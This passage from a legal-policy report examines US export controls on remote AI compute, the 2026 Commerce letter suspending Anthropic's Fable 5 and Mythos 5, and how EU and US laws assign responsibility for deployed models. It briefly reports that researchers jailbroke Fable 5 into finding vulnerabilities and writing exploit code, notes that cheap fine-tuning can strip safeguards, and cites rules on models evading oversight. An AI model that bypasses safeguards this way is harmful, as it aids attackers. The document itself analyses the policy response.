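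The legal basis for the 90-day provision is much weaker. If the Chinese group was already renting the chips before the rule existed, nobody ships anything and neither the use nor the user changes. That leaves only the service of providing capacity, which BIS used to say it did not regulate. If a court struck down this provision alone, the rest of the section could still operate. As with the Affiliates Rule, anyone who borrows from section 744.24 should copy out its wording.

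### Location, ownership or use

The November rule contains all three tests. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. It exempts recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports the shipments every month. The third test, in section 744.24, applies worldwide and depends on who uses the capacity.

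People who want to limit AI by treaty tend to prefer defining control over compute by location. Scher and colleagues make the state where the chips are located responsible for declaring them, since inspectors can visit a building and count the chips in it. The state can also enforce its orders there by cutting the power. But a data centre's location doesn't show who its customers are, and the compute rental business in South-East Asia grew because of this.

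Ownership is the easiest of the three to check before a sale, and it reflects the real worry that a government could compel a company based in its country to hand over what it has. But an ownership test fails when the owner and the user are different companies, as with the Osaka company, which would pass any such test.

The argument for defining control by use is that computing power serves whoever directs it. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that the location of the chip is "only part of the story" and that who receives the computing capability matters too. The drawback is that someone has to find out who is using the computing power and for what. A chip's location and its owner's headquarters rarely change, whereas a cloud company can gain a customer in an hour and the customer can change its program in a second.

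None of the three fully identifies who controls the chips. The Chinese group decides what the chips compute, but the Japanese company can cut off the group, or any other tenant, at any moment. In larger projects, several companies may share the power to exclude tenants.

Use is the right main test for licensing, because the rule is meant to prevent harm from what a covered company does with the capacity. A use test needs a numerical threshold and a party with a duty to know, and section 744.24 has both. Location is a better test for inspection, because inspectors need a site to visit. The duty to stop a dangerous training run should fall on the operator, because it can shut off the customer's access without anyone else's cooperation. The law should require the operator to keep this power when it signs a lease. The customer's identity and the location of the owner's headquarters are not much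 help in assigning this duty.

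## When access to a running model counts as a transfer

The November rule on remote access to chips still depends on somebody supplying hardware. Five months earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted two AI models that customers used over a network without receiving the weights. Export law covers exports, transfers and releases, so the department had to treat answering a customer's prompt as sending the customer the model.

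### From the launch to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

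On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export or deemed re-export" of either model. The requirement applied to every destination and to every "foreign person", wherever they were. That term covers any company incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's staff.

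Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access with no contractual remedy.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

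On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

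### The two powers behind the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions on which Lutnick relied:

- Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports or transfers of an item, because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach foreign military intelligence.

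An expert cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the first power before. The second power matches the reason Lutnick gave, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

Neither provision makes a model a controlled item or treats a conversation with it as an export. The letter was lawful only if existing law already did both.

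### Whether a model is "technology"

The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Under both definitions, information counts as technology only in relation to another item, as a blueprint does to an engine. The letter named the two models but did not identify the items they were necessary for. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

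Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have meant to control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The weights fit the definition best, but ordinary customers never receive them. Customers do receive outputs, and some of these, such as instructions for attacking a network, might be information necessary for using controlled hacking software.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter mentioned neither outputs nor any controlled item that outputs would help someone make. The outputs theory also covers only some answers. If a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix the layout of a web page, the reply isn't necessary for anything on the control list. The department could justify blocking that developer only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate harmless requests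 from dangerous ones. The company and the government disagreed on this point.

### Whether an answer is a "release"

Even if the model is technology, giving a foreign person inside the United States access to it is a "deemed export" only when somebody releases the technology to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user types a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

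The department's best reply is that a rival could distill the model by collecting enough of its answers to train another with much of the same ability. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious reconstruction should make a chatbot's answer a release when it doesn't make object code one.

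The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation requires many answers from the model, and a typical customer's prompts reveal almost nothing about it. The risk would justify restricting bulk collection of answers, but not banning every foreign user.

If the department had won this argument, Anthropic could have invoked the regulations' exclusion for software that is already widely disseminated, a defence Harvard Law Review considers plausible. If every answer released the model, Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the public for three days before the letter arrived. The department could reply that offering a hosted service is not the same as publishing the model, but that comes close to conceding that customers never received it. This problem doesn't arise for Mythos 5, because only selected partners could use it.

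### A broad and a narrow reading

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts the letter covered: sending a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Read literally, these terms might have allowed Anthropic to continue serving customers everywhere if it kept the weights on American servers and away from foreign staff.

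Lutnick's second letter makes that reading hard to defend. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as permitting trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". The partners' foreign employees would not have needed an exemption if using a hosted model had already been unrestricted.

Mayer Brown gives two possible readings of the department's claim. On the broad reading, any company that sells AI services over a network may need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign employees who build or maintain its systems. On the narrow reading, BIS was concerned with what these two models could produce for an attacker and made no claim over AI models in general.

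The department's conduct supports the narrow reading, since it lifted the restrictions after Anthropic fixed one jailbreak, but the wording supports the broad one because nothing in the main sentence limits it to cyberattacks. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that a licence was "no longer required", which implies that Anthropic had needed one until then.

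### Objections and the department's defence

The letter contradicted the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own advice on cloud services, which was still on its website, and a bill to extend export law to remote access was still before Congress. The letter also applied worldwide under a provision about particular countries, section 744.22. BIS's published text of that section names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further country groups.

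The section also covers "diversion", which is an argument for going beyond that list. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Canada, so a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade. That risk justifies checking customers in other countries, but it is a poor reason to cut off every Canadian. It is a worse reason to lock out foreign researchers whom Anthropic had already hired and could identify, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

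"Is informed" letters are usually much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what criteria the department would use to lift the restrictions and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

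Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did its technical assessments. He also said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do.

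Kessler's answer on procedure may be adequate for section 744.22(b), which allows BIS to inform a company individually, but it doesn't address the separate section 4817 process that the members of Congress asked about. Even a thorough evaluation of risk doesn't establish that giving someone access to a model is an export.

The evidence of risk is also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same Center tested its safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether this gap was large enough to justify the letter.

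Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing advanced models. For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June under which developers may voluntarily show the government their models before release. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't take part. Spencer Fane notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing and argues that the threat of such letters makes the voluntary scheme coercive. The firm represented a company that sued over the directive, but Kessler's remark supports the firm's argument.

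### A lawsuit without a ruling

That company was Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model.

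Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access is a release. In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included working with the government on standards for future releases. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provided no hearing or appeal.

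On 3 August, five senators were still asking which legal authorities the administration would use for such restrictions, whether it would apply export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States, and how a company could contest a decision (letter published by Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The November rule on remote access doesn't settle the matter, because its licence requirement applies to supplying chips.

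### A clause on weights and a clause on access

A legislator who wanted to avoid this uncertainty could choose between two clauses. One might read: *no person may, without a licence, send the weights of a listed model abroad or let a foreign person read or copy them.* The other might read: *no person may, without a licence, let a foreign person use a listed model.* They give different answers in most of the situations that Anthropic faced or might have faced:

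| Event | Weights clause | Access clause |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights | Licence | Licence, if the engineer can run the model |
| The same engineer only sends prompts | No licence | Licence |
| A cloud company copies the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt | Licence | No licence until a foreign person can use the copy |
| A developer in Toronto uses the model over a network | No licence | Licence |
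| An American in Chicago uses the jailbreak | No licence | No licence |

To comply with the weights clause, Anthropic would have had to find out where its copies of the weights were and which employees could read them. An employer can do this from its own records, and customers would not have noticed. But the clause would not have dealt with the jailbreak, because anyone could have kept sending the same prompts.

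The access clause would have addressed foreign use of the jailbreak, but only by requiring the company to know every user's nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. A network address shows roughly where someone is, so it would not identify a Canadian living in Seattle as foreign. With a business account, the provider may see only the customer, which in Legion's case was an American company, and not the individual users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

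An access clause should therefore depend on facts a provider already has or can collect when a customer signs up, such as where a business is incorporated and where it will use the model. It should also give providers time to comply and require an immediate cut-off only for accounts the authorities can name. The annex to Lutnick's second letter is a workable template for a restricted model like Mythos 5, because the provider checks a list of organisations rather than each employee. For a public model, the authorities should first publish which capabilities require a licence. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could do this through 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list.

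Neither clause covers the American in Chicago, who could do as much damage with the jailbreak as a user abroad. If the harm comes from particular outputs, the law should require the provider to block those outputs for everyone. Anthropic did this with its new classifier without needing to know anyone's nationality.

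## Deciding who answers for a deployed system

A duty to block dangerous outputs has to fall on somebody, and most AI services involve at least a model developer, a company that builds a product on the model and a customer that uses the product. Statutes usually assign the duty by defining roles, such as provider, manufacturer or developer, and listing the acts that put a company in each role, without using the word "control".

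### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act creates two main roles: the provider, which supplies AI under its own name, and the deployer, which uses a system "under its authority". Under the full definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider may have someone else develop its AI, and the role also covers suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

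A company becomes a provider when it places a system or model on the market or puts a system into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the system or model in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying the system directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it in-house. The second definition mentions systems but not models, which matters for a model that never leaves the company that trained it.

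The test for a provider is mostly formal. If a bank orders a loan-scoring tool from a contractor and sells it to other banks under its own brand, the bank is the provider, even though the contractor knows far more about how it works. The test does give customers and regulators a single name to look for.

"Under its authority" is harder to establish from records. It refers to the right to decide on a system's use, and a deployer with that right may have very little technical power. A clinic that subscribes to a hosted tool for sorting patients by urgency is the deployer, even though it can't alter the model, only stop using it.

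The phrase is also unclear when staff ignore the rules. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. If a recruiter ranks job applicants with a chatbot that the employer has banned, the employer never authorised the use, but the recruiter isn't acting privately. The employer should still count as the deployer, because otherwise it could avoid a deployer's duties by issuing a ban and not enforcing it. A drafter can settle the point by writing "in the course of its business" instead.

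### Taking over the provider's role

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and those that serve as safety components in certain products. This happens if the company puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a firm that sells a general writing assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider because it changed the system's purpose.

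A modification is substantial, regardless of how much compute it uses, if the original provider did not plan for it in its compliance assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

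The paragraph has a large exception, which applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the new provider with all the duties and little of the information it needs. The exception is also badly worded, because it covers all of "this paragraph", including the part that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, a provider that writes the sentence no longer has to help but remains a provider. The legislators presumably meant to remove only the duty to help, and anyone who copies the clause should limit the exception to that duty.

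The amended Article 25 also requires suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but publishers of general-purpose models are not. On a literal reading, a company that publishes such a model needs a written agreement with every business that builds the model into a high-risk system, including businesses the company doesn't know about.

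None of this binds anyone yet. The July amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety law.

### The one-third guideline for modified models

Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies such a model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide a test. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

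For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modification is therefore 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so anyone whose modification of this model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. If the original model does not pose systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification and the data used for it.

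Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the threshold for the relevant class of model, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk. Suppose a company modifies the model in the example with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The company is well under the cutoff if the developer has published its training figure, but if the figure is secret and the company can't estimate it, the same work puts the company over the cutoff and makes it a provider.

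A small fine-tune that removes safeguards falls far below either threshold. Suppose somebody trains a trillion-parameter model on ten examples of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, and goes through them ten times. At six operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 17 million times fewer than 10²⁵. Gomes criticises this gap in the EU guidance.

The Commission has some room to depart from its own figure, because the criterion is only indicative and the underlying test concerns systemic risk, which removing safeguards can increase. But the guidelines don't mention this case, and a modifier who relied on the published figure would have a fair complaint if the Commission departed from it.

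The guidelines also imply that the original developer remains responsible for modifications below the one-third line. They justify that line partly on the ground that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the smaller ones and include them in its own risk assessment. This allocation is reasonable before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. After the weights are published, it leaves nobody with both a provider's duties and the power to fix an altered copy.

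When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, whether the customer or the original provider has modified it has to be decided case by case, according to a footnote in the guidelines. The footnote adds that who controls the weights may be an important factor. With a hosted service, the developer usually controls them. The modified model would then count as a later stage of the developer's own model, and the customer would not become its provider, however much computation it bought.

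When a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that downloads the model and builds it into a product for that market becomes the model's provider. The company would then have to document training in which it took no part. Without this rule, the model would have no provider. The rule also gives companies a reason to choose models whose developers accept the role, but it doesn't give them the facts that only the developer knows.

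### The manufacturer's control after a sale

EU liability law has a separate and much more explicit test of control, and the Commission's guidelines don't apply there. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026).

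The directive defines "manufacturer's control" in two parts:

- The manufacturer carries out a change to the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else's. This includes adding a component and supplying an update.
- The manufacturer "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through somebody else.

The directive's definition of control has no "and" or "or" between its parts. "Or" is the better reading, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within their control. If control also required them to have carried out or approved a change, a manufacturer could escape this liability by doing nothing.

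A manufacturer can ordinarily avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Courts can also judge the product's safety as of when it left that control, which may be years after the sale.

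Suppose a company starts selling an app in January 2027 that advises diabetics on insulin doses and relies on a hosted language model. A patient is injured in 2029. The outcome depends on what went wrong in between:

1. The app's maker issued a faulty update. It is liable, although the app was safe when the patient bought it.
2. Researchers reported a dangerous flaw in 2028, and the maker never fixed it. It is liable for the missing update, because it was able to supply one.
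3. The model's developer changed the hosted model and the answers got worse. The maker is liable because it chose to build the model into its app, and the developer is also liable if its component was defective.
4. A clinic altered the app without permission and supplied its own version to patients. If the change was substantial, the clinic counts as the manufacturer. The original maker can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control.

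This test depends on what the manufacturer can do, whether or not it does it, much like the American test for foreign investment. It suits software well, since there is no good reason to treat a company that can quickly update every copy as if it lost control of the product after selling it.

The test is less clear for open-weight models. A publisher can always supply a new version but can't make anyone install it. Under the test's wording, the ability to supply a new version is enough, so the publisher keeps "control" of copies it can't update. The sensible limit is to treat a publisher as having met its responsibility if it promptly offers a fix and announces it.

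Consent causes a similar problem. Most open licences allow anyone to modify the model, and if this counts as consent, every stranger's fine-tune is within the publisher's control. The directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as a manufacturer, but on that reading the rule would hardly ever apply to open models. Courts should therefore look for consent to the particular change, which a developer gives when it runs a customer's fine-tuning job on its own servers.

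Removing safeguards might not count as a substantial modification. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change qualifies only if it creates or increases a hazard and also alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. If a developer's assessment lists the removal of safeguards, the developer may have foreseen the change, and the person who makes it would then not be a manufacturer on this ground. A careless developer that never considered the removal would therefore be better placed to shift responsibility than a careful one that did. A drafter should drop the foresight condition for changes that disable a safety measure.

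Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. If a coding agent wipes a company's customer database, the company has to rely on its contract or on other national law. The directive also excludes non-commercial open-source software, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who strips a model's safeguards and gives the result away.

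### Developers and affiliates in California and New York

The two main American state laws on advanced models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, focus on the company that trained the model. The RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and, after amendments signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws use the term "frontier developer" for someone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, is presumed dangerous enough for the EU's strictest model rules but falls outside both American laws.

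Neither law has an equivalent of the deployer in European law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which describes the New York act as first signed, notes that the act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. These laws therefore place no duties on a hospital that relies on a frontier model or on a customer that fine-tunes one cheaply.

The heavier duties fall on "large" developers. New York originally identified them by the computation they used. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's test of annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small laboratory with generous investors could train a model as capable as a large company's and have lighter duties.

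The word "control" appears in these laws mainly in the definition of "affiliate". In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, and California's definition is the same. California counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's in its $500 million test, so a group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a separate company.

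But the definition doesn't explain what control is. Suppose a laboratory earns $200 million a year, and an investor with revenue of $2 billion owns 49 percent of it and can veto its budget. The investor would not count under OFAC's ownership rule, but it would have control under the foreign investment rules. The legislators took the formula for affiliates from American securities regulation but left out its definition of control, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. A court would probably borrow that definition, and the veto might well satisfy it, but the legislators could have settled which definition applies by including it.

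The EU also looks at corporate groups, but to decide who supervises a system. Since July 2026 its AI Office has generally been the sole supervisor of a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same "undertaking", developed both the model and the system. The Office supervises those who deploy the system only if they belong to that undertaking too, so a bank that uses another company's chatbot answers to its national authority.

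### Use inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model in-house for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Staff might use it to write software, run experiments or train its successor. The law's definition of deployment determines whether anyone has duties during that time.

California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company does not require one. The law covers internal use separately. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that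 a model evades oversight, and send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

According to IRMI, New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". "Operating" seems to cover a model that runs on a server in Albany, even if only its developer's engineers use it.

The AI Act is less clear. A company that builds an AI *system* for its own use becomes its provider by putting it into service, but a *model* has a provider only once somebody places it on the market. The Commission's guidelines extend that phrase to models a company uses only internally, if what the company supplies to others depends on that use or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trains a model to decide claims is clearly covered. A laboratory whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its public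 chatbot is arguably covered. A laboratory that uses its model only to help design the next one probably isn't, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

The timing rules partly make up for this. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run, and a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Providers must also assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. Some duties therefore apply during the months of internal use if the developer plans to market the model. The gap remains for models that the developer means to keep to itself, which may be among its most capable.

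California's approach is better here because it keeps "deploy" for release to outsiders, as most people use the word, and names internal use as a separate source of risk. A drafter who prefers a single term can define deployment as *any use of the model other than testing, including by the developer's own staff*. The clause should also state whether an affiliate counts as a third party. Otherwise a developer could give its model to a sister company with thousands of employees and still call the use internal.

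### Four uses of one model

The table applies the rules to a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is enough for all of these laws to cover it. The AI Act column shows who has the model provider's duties.

| Use of the model | AI Act | Product liability directive | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's company | The developer, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights; otherwise probably nobody | The developer, if it uses the model commercially in the EU and a defect injures someone | The developer |
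| Sold through an API | The developer | The maker of the final product, and the developer if the model was a defective component | The developer |
| Fine-tuned by a customer | The developer, unless the customer modified the model itself and used more than a third of the original computation | The developer, if it consented to the change; the customer, if it supplies a substantially modified version without consent | The developer |
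| Downloaded | The publisher, or whoever builds the model into a product for the EU if the publisher has excluded that market | The publisher, if it acted commercially, and the maker of any product built on the model | The developer |

Under the American laws, the responsible company never changes, so everyone knows in advance who has to comply. But the laws don't cover decisions that other companies make after release. The liability directive tracks those decisions most closely, though this leads to more disputes about who controlled what.

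### Whether responsibility should follow control

The essay on dri.es argues that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant decision. Model developers would answer for testing and release, and repositories for the origin and integrity of the files they host. Companies that build products would answer for what the AI can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

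The reasoning is that control shows "who could still have changed the outcome". A duty placed on anyone else costs money and prevents nothing.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, part of the July 2026 amendments, sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system meant for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. According to the preamble, providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, might also be expected to track and report misuse, and the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system. "Effective control" here means a continuing hold over a hosted service, unlike in international law, where the term refers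 to control over armed groups or territory.

The usual objection is that when several companies share control, each can blame the others. If a pharmacy's AI agent sends a patient the wrong medicine, the model's developer can blame the permissions that the software company gave the agent, the software company can blame the model's mistake, and both can blame the pharmacist who turned off the approval step. All three could have prevented the injury, so each can plausibly argue that another should have. The dri.es essay concedes that open weights make it harder to say who is responsible.

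For compensation, the liability directive contains a good answer to the objection. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover all of it from any one of them, and that company can then pursue the others. The patient doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who controlled what, which may take years. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a company owes the patient, and a company can't exclude its liability by contract. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If no manufacturer or importer in the EU can be identified, even a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month.

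Joint liability does much less to prevent harm than to compensate people for it. If three companies must all watch for the same failure, each may assume that another is watching. Duties to act in advance need one named party, which is why the AI Act replaces the old provider of a high-risk system with the new one instead of keeping both. The liability directive can add defendants because it only settles who pays after the harm has happened.

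A company can also reduce its responsibility by giving up control. Under the directive, a manufacturer that can't update its product isn't liable for failing to update it. A developer that hosts its model has to keep correcting it, while one that publishes the weights can say it no longer controls the copies. In the insulin example, a maker that removed the update function before selling the app would reduce its liability but leave its patients worse off.

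The directive limits this incentive, because courts consider a product's design and foreseeable use when judging whether it was defective. An insulin app that nobody can correct may be defective from the day it goes on sale. A regulator could make this explicit by requiring a provider to show, before it gives up the power to update or withdraw a system, that the system is safe without that power.

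## Keeping the power to stop or change a deployed system

A developer may be able to monitor how people use a deployed system, update it, restrict what it does, withdraw it from supply or shut it down. It can keep some of these forms of control and lose others. The EU's AI Act separates the last two. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching more customers, while recalling it includes disabling the copies customers already have.

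Which abilities the developer keeps depends mostly on how it delivers the model:

| Ability | API on the developer's servers | Model in a customer's cloud account | Model on an isolated government network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Only what the customer or cloud company passes on | No | No |
| Update | Yes, for everyone at once | Can offer a new version | Can offer a new model, which the government tests first | Can publish a new version |
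| Restrict | Yes, by blocking requests or accounts | By training and contract, and through the cloud company's checks | By training and contract | By training, which users can undo, and by licence |
| Withdraw from new users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, once copies circulate |
| Shut down running copies | Yes | Only with the cloud company's or customer's help | No | No |

Anthropic had all five abilities over its API in June 2026, when it disabled two models for everyone. The cloud account is the least settled case, because the developer can ask for a shutdown but can't carry it out. A law could address this by requiring the cloud company to act on the developer's notice.

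### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

California came close to requiring developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training certain large models. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million.

Critics of the early drafts feared that this included copies on other people's computers. No developer can switch those off, so the clause would in effect have banned open-weight models of that size. After amendment, a full shutdown meant ending the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives *controlled by the developer*. The duty to report safety incidents had a similar limit. Foley & Lardner (2024) describe a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that affected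 a covered model or any derivatives "within the control of the developer".

The amendment made it possible to comply, but the bill never defined "controlled". For a model in a customer's cloud account, the developer could have argued that it had no control because it could not enter the account. A regulator could have answered that the developer could end the service just by calling the cloud company. Because the duty covered only what the developer controlled, a developer could also avoid most of it by publishing the weights.

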